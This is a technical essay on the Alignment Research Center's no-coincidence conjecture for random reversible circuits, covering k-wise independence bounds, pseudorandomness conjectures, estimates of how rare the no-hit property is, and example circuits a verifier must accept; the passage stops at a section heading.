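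ARC's gates avoid both problems. A uniformly random three-bit gate moves 000 to another string with probability 7/8, and most such gates are not affine. Much of the earlier literature uses a smaller set called DES[2], after the cipher DES. A DES[2] gate XORs one bit with any of the 16 possible functions of two other bits. The set includes the Toffoli gate, the NOT gate, and a gate that flips its target when the other two bits are both 0. Half of the 16 functions are 1 when both inputs are 0, so half of the gates change the all-zero string.

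With either gate set, a circuit on four or more wires can compute only even permutations, which are compositions of an even number of swaps. This excludes half of all permutations. Every three-bit gate can be built from swaps of two three-bit strings. On m wires, each such swap happens once for every setting of the other m − 3 wires. There are 2^(m−3) settings, which is an even number if m is at least four, so every three-bit gate gives an even permutation, and so does every circuit of them. *Simple Permutations Mix Even Better* (Brodsky and Hoory, 2008) cites a classical result of Coppersmith and Grossman that DES[2] gates generate all the even permutations.

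This is harmless because parity cannot be determined without seeing nearly all of the outputs. Given the outputs on all but two inputs, there are two ways to fill in the rest, one giving an even permutation and the other an odd one. The outputs of a random even permutation on up to 2ᵐ − 2 inputs therefore have exactly the same distribution as those of a random permutation. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (Chen, Haah and colleagues, 2024) also uses this fact. Property P is exactly as common among even permutations as among odd ones, because swapping the outputs of two inputs that do not end in n zeros changes the parity but not the property.

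### Approximate k-wise independence

Mathematicians can prove that random reversible circuits resemble random permutations on a fixed number k of inputs. A random permutation is ε-approximately k-wise independent if, for any k distinct inputs, the joint distribution of the outputs is within total variation distance ε of the uniform distribution on lists of k distinct strings. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a random circuit meets this condition, someone who picks k inputs in advance and sees the outputs has an advantage of at most ε in guessing whether they came from the circuit or from a uniformly random permutation, even with unlimited computing power.

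Reversible circuits made only of two-bit gates can fail to resemble random permutations because they compute affine permutations. For all inputs x and y, the outputs of an affine permutation on x, y, x ⊕ y and the all-zero string XOR to zero. Random affine permutations are 3-wise independent, but any three of these outputs determine the fourth.

There is also a limit on k, set by the number of circuits. For n = 100, ARC's recipe gives fewer than 2^(3.6 × 10⁷) circuits on 300 wires. The outputs on k inputs take up about 300 × k bits, so once k is above about 120,000, these circuits cannot produce most of the possible lists of outputs. In general, random circuits of polynomial size can be k-wise independent only for polynomial k.

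To prove k-wise independence, one runs k distinct inputs through the same circuit and writes the strings as the rows of a k × m table. Each gate applies the same operation to three columns in every row, and the rows always stay distinct. If the gates are random, the table takes a random walk on the set of tables with distinct rows. The circuit is approximately k-wise independent once the walk's distribution is close to uniform from every starting table.

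The speed depends on the walk's spectral gap. The matrix of transition probabilities has largest eigenvalue 1, which belongs to the uniform distribution, since a step leaves that distribution unchanged. If the next eigenvalue is β, the gap is 1 − β, and each step multiplies any remaining deviation from uniform by at most β. A walk that starts at a single table begins very far from uniform, because there are about 2^(mk) tables. The number of steps needed for an error of ε is therefore of order

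(mk + log(1/ε)) / gap.

For k = 1, one can work out the gap by hand. A random gate on three random wires replaces their bits with fresh random ones and misses any given wire with probability 1 − 3/m. This probability is the second eigenvalue, so the gap is 3/m, or 1/100 with 300 wires. In ARC's circuit, a single layer reaches every wire, so one layer makes the output on any one input exactly uniform. With more inputs, the gates also have to remove the correlations between their outputs, and the gap is much harder to bound.

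### From Gowers to the current bounds

Timothy Gowers, whose no-coincidence principle ARC set out to formalise, also introduced this way of studying random reversible circuits. In 1996 he proved that the gap is at least one over a polynomial in m and k. For fixed k, his bound on the number of gates grows like m⁸. Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff improved this bound in 2005, and Brodsky and Hoory improved it again.

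Brodsky and Hoory compared the walk with an easier one that picks a row and replaces it with a random string not already in the table. The easier walk has a gap of order 1/k. A permutation that moves only three strings can carry out each of its steps. It sends x to y, y to z and z to x, where x is the old row, y is the new one and z is not in the table. A sequence of about m gates can produce this permutation and so simulate the step. Brodsky and Hoory randomised the sequence so that no gate appears in too many of the simulations at the same point. The original walk's gap is then smaller than the easier walk's by at most a factor of order m², so it is at least of order 1/(m²k).

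Later work used methods that physicists had developed for random quantum circuits. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) raised the proven gap to about 1/(mk). Chen and colleagues then removed the dependence on k, proving a gap of order 1/m³ for every k, and of 1/m up to logarithmic factors for k up to roughly 2^(m/6.1). They started from a set of permutations, found by Kassabov, for which the walk's gap does not shrink as k grows. They showed that about m three-bit gates can implement each of these permutations, and then converted the structured walk into one with independent random gates.

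The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The gates act one at a time, each on a random triple of wires. The last column gives the number of gates that suffices for an error of 2^(−mk).

| Result | 1/gap | Number of gates |
|---|---|---|
| Gowers, 1996 | m²(m² + k)(m³ + k) | m³k(m² + k)(m³ + k) |
| Hoory and co-authors, 2005 | m²k² | m³k³ |
| Brodsky and Hoory | m²k | m³k² |
| He and O'Donnell | mk | m²k² |
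| Chen and colleagues | m | m²k |

The bound in the last row also holds for multiplicative error, a stricter measure that roughly requires the probability of every possible list of outputs to be within a small percentage of its correct value. Gretta, He and Pelecanos (2024) showed in *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* that fewer gates are enough when a larger error is allowed, about mk · log(1/ε) up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed error, this is close to the minimum, because the outputs contain about mk random bits and each choice of a gate and its wires supplies only on the order of log m bits.

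He and O'Donnell's main theorem is about brickwork circuits, which have a more regular layout. The wires lie in a line, each gate acts on three neighbouring wires, and successive layers are shifted like courses of bricks. They have since withdrawn the paper as a separate work because they merged it with a follow-up on higher-dimensional layouts. The merged paper, by Gay and colleagues, includes the brickwork theorem with the same depth.

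| Layout of the m wires | Depth, up to logarithmic factors | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Line | m · k² | 2^(−mk) |
| Square grid | √m · k³ | 2^(−√m · k) |
| Lattice of fixed dimension D ≥ 3 | m^(1/D) · k³ | 2^(−m^(1/D)) |

In the second layout, line circuits act on all the rows of the grid at once, then on all the columns, and continue alternating between the two. If the table's k rows already differ on a large set of wires, a random permutation of the strings on those wires has almost the same effect as replacing the table's columns for those wires with fresh random bits. If the k rows don't differ there, a few more rounds in the other direction are very likely to separate them.

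For each layout, the dependence on m is the best possible. Outputs cannot be even pairwise independent until every wire has had a chance to affect every other wire. On a line, each layer can carry an influence only a few wires along. With random wiring, one wire can affect three wires after one layer and nine after two, so six layers could be enough for an influence to reach all the wires in a 300-wire circuit.

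### Whether the theorems cover ARC's wiring

None of these theorems covers the circuit as ARC defines it. Gay and colleagues study layered circuits, but with fixed layouts. Chen and colleagues use the same gates as ARC and choose the wires at random, but they place one gate at a time, so one wire may go through several gates in a row while another goes through none.

The gap from the second setting does carry over to ARC's layers. Each layer applies one gate to a random triple of wires, which is one step of Chen and colleagues' walk, and n − 1 more gates to the other wires. Averaging over all 8! choices for a gate is a projection, meaning doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Projections for gates on separate wires commute, so the extra gates cannot undo any of the mixing. The gap for a whole layer is therefore at least the gap for a single random gate.

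It follows that about m²k of ARC's layers, up to constants and logarithmic factors, give k-wise independence with error 2^(−mk). ARC's recipe has n² = m²/9 layers, so the argument narrowly fails to cover it, even for small k. The argument is loose because it counts only one of the n gates in each layer. For k = 1, it requires more than m² layers, although one is enough. It would be surprising if ARC's depth were really too small, and with n³ layers, k-wise independence would be proven for k almost up to order n. ARC requires only that the circuits be deep enough to mix well, so the conjecture could use n³ layers instead of n².

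### What remains a conjecture

ARC's post relies on a stronger resemblance when it models a random circuit as a random permutation. It cites the conjecture that random reversible circuits of depth about n, up to logarithmic factors, are pseudorandom permutations. If this is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish such a circuit from a uniformly random permutation with more than negligible advantage, even if it makes polynomially many queries and chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers.

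No theorem about k-wise independence can establish that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom. For any fixed polynomial k, an efficient algorithm can make more than k queries, and polynomial-size circuits cannot be k-wise independent for superpolynomial k. Pseudorandomness therefore has to depend on the algorithm's limited computing power.

For the same reason, a proof that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom would show that P ≠ NP. Querying ARC's circuit with n = 100 on 130,000 inputs gives 3.9 × 10⁷ bits of output. There are fewer than 2^(3.6 × 10⁷) circuits of this size, so almost certainly none of them matches a truly random permutation on those inputs. Whether a matching circuit exists is a question in NP, since the circuit would be a certificate. If P were equal to NP, an efficient algorithm could answer this question for every n and so distinguish random circuits from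 random permutations, which would contradict pseudorandomness. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026), in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, attribute the general form of the pseudorandomness conjecture, for sufficiently deep circuits, to Gowers and describe it as still wide open.

The basis for the figure of depth n is weaker now than when ARC published its post. Hoory et al. had conjectured that a permutation composed of simple local steps is pseudorandom if it is 4-wise independent with exponentially small error. They chose four because affine circuits show that three is too few, and nobody knew an efficient attack on a 4-wise independent composition of this kind. With k = 4, the brickwork theorem gives this independence at depth about m, so if the conjecture held, brickwork circuits of that depth would be pseudorandom.

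*When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly* (Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro, 2025) refuted a common form of that conjecture. For any constant k, it constructs random local steps whose composition is approximately k-wise independent, yet an efficient algorithm can distinguish that composition from a random permutation. A step may act on all the wires at once, provided each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. ARC's layers fit this description because each output bit depends on three input bits. But the counterexample uses specially designed steps, including a form of counter, rather than uniformly random gates. It therefore removes a general argument that random circuits are pseudorandom, but does not show that they aren't.

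Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba found a similar failure for quantum circuits whose steps act on at most two quantum bits. They suggest looking instead at independence whose order grows with the number of wires. Neither counterexample achieves this with local steps. Existing theorems already give this kind of independence for reversible circuits of polynomial depth, but nobody has shown that it implies pseudorandomness.

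In their 2024 paper, He and O'Donnell argued that reversible circuits can also be designed to compute pseudorandom permutations, using a standard construction by Luby and Rackoff. The construction is secure if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. The merged paper omits this argument. Even if the result holds, it applies to circuits with a designed structure, while ARC's soundness condition is about circuits whose gates and wires are random.

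Even a proof that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom in the standard sense would not by itself rule out that many of them have property P. Hits, like the all-zero outputs in ARC's previous version, are too rare to find by sampling, so an efficient algorithm could hardly detect their absence. Pairwise independence with a small enough error would be enough to show that few random circuits have property P.

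## How rare the property is and why the circuit has 3n wires

If a random reversible circuit on 3n wires behaved exactly like a uniformly random permutation of the 3n-bit strings, we could easily estimate its chance of having property P. The Alignment Research Center uses this model to argue that P is an outrageous coincidence.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and equally many outputs that do, out of 2³ⁿ strings in total. A random permutation therefore sends any given input to an output ending in n zeros with probability 2²ⁿ/2³ⁿ = 2^(-n). The expected number of hits is 2²ⁿ × 2^(-n) = 2ⁿ. If the inputs were independent of each other, the probability that they all miss would be

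(1 − 2^(-n))^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(-2ⁿ).

With n = 10, the expected number of hits is 1,024, and the chance of no hits is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. With n = 100, the expected number is about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

The inputs are not quite independent, because each miss uses up an output that doesn't end in n zeros and so makes the next input slightly more likely to hit. An exact count gives a probability of one in 70 for n = 1, one in 217 for n = 2 and about one in 9,550 for n = 3, while ARC's estimate of e^(-2ⁿ) gives one in 7, one in 55 and one in 2,981. For large n, the exact probability is smaller than the estimate by a factor of about 2.7, which is far too little to affect the argument.

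### Why a third of the wires

ARC's post doesn't explain why the circuit has 3n wires, but the previous version of the conjecture suggests a reason. That version was about circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never output all zeros. A reversible circuit computes a permutation, so it produces every possible output. For any reversible circuit on 3n wires, exactly 2²ⁿ inputs give outputs that end in n zeros, so the property has to restrict the inputs as well.

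P concerns only inputs whose last n bits are zero, which leaves 2n input bits free. It depends on only n of the output bits, so the circuit again acts as a function from 2n bits to n bits.

If the n zeros at either end were replaced by any other fixed pattern of n bits, the resulting property would be equally common in ARC's random circuit. This is because uniformly random gates stay uniformly random when you negate some wires before the first layer or after the last one.

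Comparing other proportions shows why the circuit has 3n wires. Suppose the circuit has N wires, and the property says that no input ending in z zeros gives an output ending in z zeros. There are 2^(N−z) such inputs, and each is a hit with probability 2^(-z), so the expected number of hits is 2^(N−2z). Finding a hit by trying random inputs of this kind takes about 2^z runs. The table applies these formulas to a circuit with 300 wires.

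| Zeros at each end | Expected number of hits | Runs needed to find one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 10⁸⁴ | 1,024 |
| 50 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 145 | 1,024 | 4.5 × 10⁴³ |
| 150 | 1 | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ |

With ten zeros, V could reject nearly every random circuit after running it on a few thousand inputs. The conjecture would then be true for the same uninteresting reason as the version about circuits that always output 1.

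With 150 zeros, which is the case N = 2n, nobody could find a hit by sampling, but there is only one to find on average. A random permutation would have none with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V would have to accept all of those circuits, so it could not reject 99% of random ones. (The same 37% appears when a circuit on 3n wires leaves n of them idle.)

With 145 zeros, a random circuit would have 1,024 hits on average, and the chance of it having none, and therefore having the property, is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. But ARC's recipe can produce about 10^8,400,000 different circuits on 300 wires, so many would have the property by luck, and there would be no reason to expect each of them to have a structure that explains it.

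When a third of the wires must be zero, the expected number of hits and the number of runs needed to find one are both 2ⁿ, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. Sampling therefore takes too many runs to find a hit, and there are too many expected hits for chance to produce the property in circuits of polynomial size. Any fixed fraction between zero and a half would also work for large enough circuits, but a third makes the two quantities equal.

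### Too unlikely for any circuit at all

The case of 145 zeros shows what ARC means by "outrageous". As with the triangle counts, the property must be so unlikely that no circuit would have it by chance, which is a stronger requirement than being unlikely for one random circuit.

One can test P against this standard with a union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which here is the number of circuits multiplied by e^(-2ⁿ). ARC gives no figures for this, but they can be calculated from its recipe.

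In each layer, there are (3n)!/(6ⁿ · n!) ways to divide the wires into n groups of three, since neither the order of the groups nor the order within a group matters. There are 40,320ⁿ ways to choose the gates. The product is (3n)!/n! × 6,720ⁿ, and with n² layers the number of circuits is

((3n)!/n! × 6,720ⁿ)^(n²).

The number of different permutations is smaller than the number of circuits, because many circuits compute the same permutation. At least one circuit can be expected to have P by chance only if there are at least e^(2ⁿ) circuits, which means the natural logarithm of their number is at least 2ⁿ.

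| n | Wires | Gates | Logarithm of number of circuits | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 14,768 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 45 | 3,375 | 52,519 | 32,768 |
| 16 | 48 | 4,096 | 64,258 | 65,536 |
| 20 | 60 | 8,000 | 129,020 | 1,048,576 |

The expected number of circuits with P is e^19,751 at n = 15 and e^(-1,278), or about 10^(-555), at n = 16. It then falls so fast that the sum over all n ≥ 16 is almost equal to the n = 16 term.

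It takes about 92,700 bits to specify one of ARC's circuits with n = 16, and the chance of P holding by luck is about one in 2^94,500. Even someone who searched every circuit of this size would therefore not expect to find one that has P by luck.

### What V can do about lucky circuits

For n up to 15, some circuits may well have P for no reason, and completeness still requires V to accept them. They don't threaten the conjecture, because V can handle small circuits separately. Each such circuit has at most 2³⁰ (about 1.1 billion) inputs that end in n zeros, so V can run the circuit on all of them to determine whether it has P. This is slow, but the number of runs has a fixed limit, so V still runs in polynomial time. V could also contain a precomputed list of the exceptions.

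The cutoff at n = 16 applies to ARC's random circuits, while completeness covers reversible circuits of every size. Allowing more gates increases the number of possible circuits, which makes it more likely that at least one has P by chance. Each gate has at most 40,320 × 3n(3n − 1)(3n − 2)/6 possible choices of bijection and wires. A circuit could therefore have P by chance only if its number of gates, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the number of choices per gate, is at least 2ⁿ. With 300 wires (n = 100), the logarithm is about 26, so the circuit would need around 5 × 10²⁸ gates.

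A circuit that large gives V a lot of time, because V's time limit is a polynomial in the size of the circuit. If a circuit has s gates, where s is at least 2ⁿ divided by a logarithmic factor, then the number of inputs to try, 2²ⁿ, is at most s² up to logarithmic factors. Each run takes about s steps, so V can check P without advice by trying every input in about s³ steps. This argument, which isn't in ARC's post, implies that V needs advice only for circuits that are too small for chance to be a likely explanation of P.

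None of this proves that circuits with P have a structure that V could check. The union bound treats each circuit as if it were a random permutation, and this model predicts that no large circuit has P. ARC infers that any large circuit that does have P must differ from the model in some way that one can point out.

### A single negated wire

The circuit that negates every wire has property P, because it turns the n zeros at the end of an input into n ones. The Alignment Research Center gives this example and concludes that P must be much more common among actual circuits than e^(-2ⁿ).

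The model underestimates the probability of P at n = 16. ARC's recipe can produce the negating circuit by putting NOT gates in the first layer and gates that do nothing in all the others. Each individual circuit has probability e^(-64,258), so this one alone is more likely than the e^(-65,536) that the model gives for all circuits with P together.

*refuting NCP*, a set of informal notes on the no-coincidence principle, raises the same issue. The conjecture is interesting only because the heuristic estimate of e^(-2ⁿ) is wrong. If that were the true frequency, a union bound would show that no large circuit has P, and V could reject them all.

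A less drastic structure than the negating circuit gives a better lower bound on the true frequency. Suppose the circuit negates one of the last n wires and no other wire affects it. Then there are no hits, as in the earlier example with one NOT gate on the last wire. This holds whatever the circuit does to the other wires, even if they depend on this one.

A gate leaves the wire unmixed if it either negates the bit on that wire or leaves it unchanged. It negates the bit if it sends the four strings with a 0 there to the four strings with a 1. This is property P for a single gate, and 576 of the 40,320 gates have it, or one in 70. Another 576 gates leave the bit unchanged, so a random gate leaves the wire unmixed with probability 1/35.

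The wire passes through one gate in each of the n² layers, so it stays unmixed throughout with probability 35^(-n²). Each of those gates is equally likely to negate it or not, so the total number of negations is odd half the time. The probability that the circuit has P for this reason alone is

½ × 35^(-n²).

For n = 16, the lower bound is about 10^(-396), while the random-permutation model gives about 10^(-28,462). The lower bound is larger than e^(-2ⁿ) for all n ≥ 8.

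The gap is so large because a random permutation has the property only if each of the 2²ⁿ inputs misses separately, which makes the exponent the expected number of hits, 2ⁿ. In a random circuit, a negated wire makes all of these inputs miss at once. This constrains only the n² gates that the wire passes through, so the exponent is proportional to n².

The bound improves if gates can move the bit from one wire to another. A random gate passes a given input bit to one of its three output wires, possibly negated, with probability 3/35. The bit must end up on one of the last n wires, which happens at least a third of the time, and it must end up negated. This gives a lower bound of (1/6) × (3/35)^(n²), or about 10^(-274) for n = 16. The exponent is still proportional to n².

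### An upper bound from pairs of inputs

The conjecture also requires that at most 1% of random circuits have P, because otherwise no V could meet both requirements. ARC thinks this fraction very likely tends to zero, and would abandon the conjecture if it did not, since P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

Approximate pairwise independence is enough to prove this. Let X be the number of hits. For a uniformly random permutation, X has mean 2ⁿ and variance slightly below 2ⁿ. Chebyshev's inequality says that a random quantity differs from its mean by at least t with probability at most its variance divided by t². If there are no hits, X differs from its mean by 2ⁿ, so the probability of P is at most

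2ⁿ/(2ⁿ)² = 2^(-n).

This bound is far weaker than e^(-2ⁿ), but it carries over to random circuits because the calculation uses only the probabilities that single inputs and pairs of inputs are hits. If a random circuit is ε-approximately pairwise independent, the probability that both inputs in a pair are hits is off by at most ε. There are about 2⁴ⁿ ordered pairs, so the errors add at most about 2⁴ⁿε to the expected squared deviation from 2ⁿ. Dividing by (2ⁿ)² shows that they add at most about 2²ⁿε to the bound on the probability of P. If ε is below 2^(-3n), this is less than 2^(-n), and P has probability at most about 2 × 2^(-n).

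Known theorems give a small enough error for circuits close to ARC's. On 3n wires, the brickwork theorem of Gay and colleagues gives pairwise independence with error 2^(-6n) at a depth of about n, up to logarithmic factors. The result of Chen and colleagues covers circuits of n³ random gates placed one at a time, the same number of gates as in ARC's recipe. For ARC's own layers, the available argument needs slightly more than n² layers, so the upper bound is proven only for a slightly deeper version of the recipe.

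The table compares the random-permutation model with the two bounds for ARC's circuit. The last column assumes pairwise independence with error below 2^(-3n).

| n | Random-permutation model | Lower bound, one negated wire | Upper bound, pairwise independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^(-445) | 10^(-155) | 2 × 10^(-3) |
| 16 | 10^(-28,462) | 10^(-396) | 3 × 10^(-5) |
| 100 | 10^(-5.5 × 10²⁹) | 10^(-15,441) | 2 × 10^(-30) |

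### What independence of more inputs adds

Independence among more inputs lowers the upper bound. With k = 4, we can use the fourth power of the deviation instead of the square. Its mean for a random permutation is at most 3 × 2²ⁿ + 2ⁿ, and dividing by (2ⁿ)⁴ gives a bound of about 3 × 2^(-2n) on the probability. For any even k, the bound is about 2^(-kn/2) times a factor that depends only on k. The approximation error must also shrink, to about 2^(-1.5kn).

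For n³ gates placed one at a time, Chen and colleagues' theorem allows k to grow almost in proportion to n while keeping the error small enough. The upper bound is then 2^(-n²), up to constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent.

The negated wire gives a lower bound of a similar form for these circuits. Each gate misses a given wire with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n³ gates miss it with probability roughly e^(-n²). The probability that exactly one gate touches the wire and negates it is the same up to a factor of order n². The true frequency of P in this recipe is therefore about e^(-n²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so no theorem about independence could bring the upper bound down to e^(-2ⁿ).

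This does not mean that most circuits with P have a negated wire. A logarithmic factor in the exponent corresponds to an enormous factor in the number of circuits, so there could be many others that have P for less obvious reasons.

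## Three circuits the verifier must accept

Completeness requires V to accept every circuit with property P, regardless of why the circuit has it. The Alignment Research Center's post mentions three such circuits. One negates every bit, one leaves a third of its wires alone, and one evaluates a Boolean formula.

The 3n input bits form three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. P concerns only inputs in which z is all zeros. In the table, R is a permutation of the 2n-bit strings, and F is a formula with n variables.

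| Circuit | Output for the input (x, y, 00…0) | When this is a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Negates every bit | x and y with every bit flipped, then 11…1 | Never |
| Leaves x alone | x, then R(y, 00…0) | When R(y, 00…0) ends in n zeros |
| Evaluates F | (x, y, 00…0) if F(x) is true, (x, y, 11…1) if it is false | When F(x) is true |

### The circuit that negates every bit

This circuit applies one NOT gate to each of its 3n wires. Negating any one of the last n wires is enough to rule out hits, so the advice can be a one-line proof that the last wire passes through a NOT gate and no other gate. V can check this in the list of gates.

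If the circuit has many layers of three-bit gates, the bit may move from wire to wire. The advice could record, after each layer, which wire carries the bit and whether it is flipped. V checks each entry against the eight rows of one gate's truth table. V could also trace the bit without advice. A reversible gate cannot copy a bit, so at most one of its outputs always equals a given input bit or its negation.

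The proof depends on how the circuit is built, not just on the permutation it computes. Suppose we add a scrambling circuit and then its inverse after the NOT gates. The permutation stays the same, but the last wire now passes through many gates. The advice could be instructions for V to cancel the added gates in pairs, starting from the middle.

This does not always work. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (Jordan, 2013) shows that deciding whether two reversible circuits compute the same permutation is coNP-complete, even when one of the circuits does nothing. Adding a NOT gate to every wire turns this case into deciding whether a circuit negates every bit. So unless NP = coNP, every proof system lacks a short proof of this for some circuits that negate every bit. V might still accept a short proof of P for those circuits, since P requires much less than negating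 every bit.

### The circuit with idle wires

In ARC's next example, the first n wires are idle and the other 2n go through a scrambling circuit with no discernible structure. An idle wire keeps its value and has no effect on any other wire. If the first n wires kept their values but affected the scrambling, each x would give a new set of chances for a hit, and P would be about as unlikely as for a random circuit.

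With idle wires, whether (x, y, 00…0) is a hit depends only on y, which has 2ⁿ possible values. If R behaves like a random permutation, R(y, 00…0) ends in n zeros with probability 2^(-n). The expected number of values of y that give a hit is therefore 2ⁿ × 2^(-n) = 1, and the probability that none does is about

(1 − 2^(-n))^(2ⁿ) ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

An exact count gives 27% for n = 2 and 32% for n = 3.

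The expected number of hits, counting x as well, is still 2ⁿ, as in any random circuit. But if some y gives a hit, it does so with every x, so hits now come in blocks of 2ⁿ. This is why the probability of no hits is so much higher than e^(-2ⁿ).

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, do the same calculation for SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with 256 output bits. If its outputs on the 2²⁵⁶ inputs of 256 bits behave like random strings, the expected number of all-zero outputs is one, and the chance of none is again about 1/e. They attribute this kind of uncertainty to chance and distinguish it from the possibility that the argument has overlooked something.

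If a circuit with n idle wires happens to have P, there is no apparent short proof that it does. A proof would have to show that all 2ⁿ values of y miss, and R has no visible structure that would explain this. With n = 100, trying every value would take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ runs. Completeness still requires V to accept the circuit. The advice can list the idle wires, and V can check that no gate acts on them. ARC concludes that knowing these wires are idle should be enough for V to accept.

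V will then also accept circuits that have n idle wires but lack P, about 1.7 for every one that has it. A hit proves that P fails, but supplying one wouldn't stop V from accepting. V accepts a circuit if any advice string works, and a string that lists the idle wires works whether or not there is a hit.

These mistakes matter little because random circuits almost never have idle wires. A three-bit gate leaves a given wire idle if it passes that bit through unchanged and permutes the four possible values of the other two bits in a way that doesn't depend on it. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 4! = 24 do this, or one in 1,680. The wire goes through a gate in each of the n² layers, so it stays idle throughout with probability 1,680^(-n²). With n = 10, the chance that any of the first 2n wires is idle is below 10^(-321). V may accept up to 1% of random circuits, and accepting every circuit with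 an idle wire would add almost nothing to the share it accepts.

V needs some of this leniency, because circuits with fewer than n idle wires can also have P by chance. With k idle wires among the first 2n, the expected number of hits, ignoring the idle bits, is 2^(n−k), so the probability that the circuit has P is about e^(-2^(n−k)).

| Idle wires out of 300 (n = 100) | Chance of P for one circuit | Number of circuits on the other wires |
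|---|---|---|
| 75 | e^(-33,600,000) | e^14,100,000 |
| 78 | e^(-4,200,000) | e^13,900,000 |
| 100 | e^(-1) | more than e^10,000,000 |

The last column applies ARC's recipe, with 10,000 layers, to the wires that are not idle (leaving out one or two where their number is not a multiple of three). We would expect no circuits with 75 idle wires to have P by luck, but a great many with 78 would, although they would still be a minute fraction of all circuits with 78 idle wires. Unless some other feature distinguishes the circuits that have P, V has to accept every circuit with 78 idle wires, even though nearly all of them lack P.

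### The circuit built from a formula

A Boolean formula F combines true-or-false variables using AND, OR and NOT. It is satisfiable if some assignment of its variables makes it true. The formula circuit reads the values of F's variables from x. If F(x) is true, the circuit changes nothing, and if F(x) is false, it flips all n bits of z. Running the circuit twice restores every input, so it computes a permutation.

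When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros if F(x) is true and n ones if it is false. The circuit therefore has a hit exactly when F is satisfiable, and has P otherwise. Since y can take any value, the number of hits is 2ⁿ times the number of satisfying assignments. For example, with n = 2, the formula "v and w" has one satisfying assignment and gives four hits. The formula "v and not v" has none, so the circuit always flips the last two bits.

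The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes this construction in a footnote, using a Boolean circuit in place of a formula, but mistakenly writes that P holds if and only if the circuit is "satisfiable" instead of "unsatisfiable". If the footnote were right, satisfiability, which is NP-complete, would reduce to a question in coNP, and NP would equal coNP. ARC's conclusion that deciding P is coNP-hard is still correct. Stephen Cook's 1971 theorem implies that deciding unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, and any method for deciding P would also decide unsatisfiability, since one could build the circuit from the formula and check whether it has P.

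*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* combines this with the fact that a hit certifies that P fails, and concludes that deciding P is coNP-complete. So if V had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

### Scratch wires with unknown contents

The argument needs a formula circuit of polynomial size, made of small reversible gates. Evaluating F produces intermediate results, which the circuit has to store. The n wires of y are available, but P covers inputs with every possible y, so the circuit cannot rely on these wires starting at 0. *Rise of conditionally clean ancillae for efficient quantum circuit constructions* (Khattar and Gidney, 2024) calls a scratch wire clean if it starts in a known state and dirty if it doesn't. A circuit can borrow a dirty wire as long as it restores the original value afterward.

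*Quantum Uncomputation of Clean and Dirty Ancilla Qubits* (Liu, Zhou and Meng, 2026) explains the standard technique, toggle detection, with a small example. The task is to flip a bit t if p, q and r are all 1, using only Toffoli gates and a borrowed wire a with an unknown value.

1. Flip t if a and r are both 1.
2. Flip a if p and q are both 1.
3. Flip t if a and r are both 1.
4. Flip a if p and q are both 1.

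If p and q are both 1, a has different values in steps 1 and 3, so exactly one of those steps flips t when r = 1. Otherwise a doesn't change, and steps 1 and 3 cancel out. Step 4 restores a in either case.

The borrowed wire is necessary here. A gate that flips t when all the other wires are 1 swaps only two strings, so it is an odd permutation. Three-bit gates cannot produce an odd permutation on four or more wires.

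Toggle detection runs the operation on t twice, so nesting it once for each of k borrowed wires could multiply the number of gates by 2ᵏ. Khattar and Gidney avoid this by arranging the borrowed wires in a ladder. For example, they use 4n − 8 Toffoli gates and n − 2 borrowed wires to flip a bit if n other bits are all 1.

A similar ladder works for a formula that is an AND of m clauses, where each clause is an OR of variables or their negations. (Deciding unsatisfiability is coNP-complete even for formulas of this type.) The ladder has a borrowed wire for every clause except the last, followed by the target wire. Each clause has a step that flips the corresponding wire if the clause is true and the previous wire is 1. The first step depends only on its clause. The circuit runs the steps from last to first and back to the last, then repeats this sequence without the last clause's step to restore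 the borrowed wires. This takes 4(m − 1) steps in total. The formula circuit does this for each bit of z and then negates all of z. If there aren't enough wires to borrow, one can add unused variables to F, which increases n.

One can also prove coNP-hardness without dirty wires. P only concerns inputs whose last n bits are 0, so those wires can serve as clean scratch space. A circuit can evaluate F there, write the result on the last wire, reset the other scratch wires and negate the last wire. This circuit has hits for the same values of x as ARC's formula circuit.

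### What V can check in a formula circuit

V must accept the formula circuit whenever F is unsatisfiable. Sometimes the advice can include a short proof of unsatisfiability, for example that F requires both v and not v. But unless NP = coNP, no proof system has short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas.

The advice can instead consist of F itself. V builds the formula circuit for F by a standard recipe and compares it gate by gate with the circuit it received. If they match, V accepts, without determining whether F is satisfiable. It is enough to know that the circuit has no hits if F is unsatisfiable. (Disguised versions of the circuit are harder to recognise.)

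V then accepts the circuits of satisfiable formulas too, but these are also rare. The construction needs only NOT gates, Toffoli gates and gates that flip one bit if another is 1. Placing these on three wires gives 12 different gates, or 13 with the gate that does nothing, out of 40,320 three-bit gates. With n = 16, the chance that all 4,096 gates in a random circuit are among these 13 is about 10^(-14,300).

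### Checking structure instead of proofs

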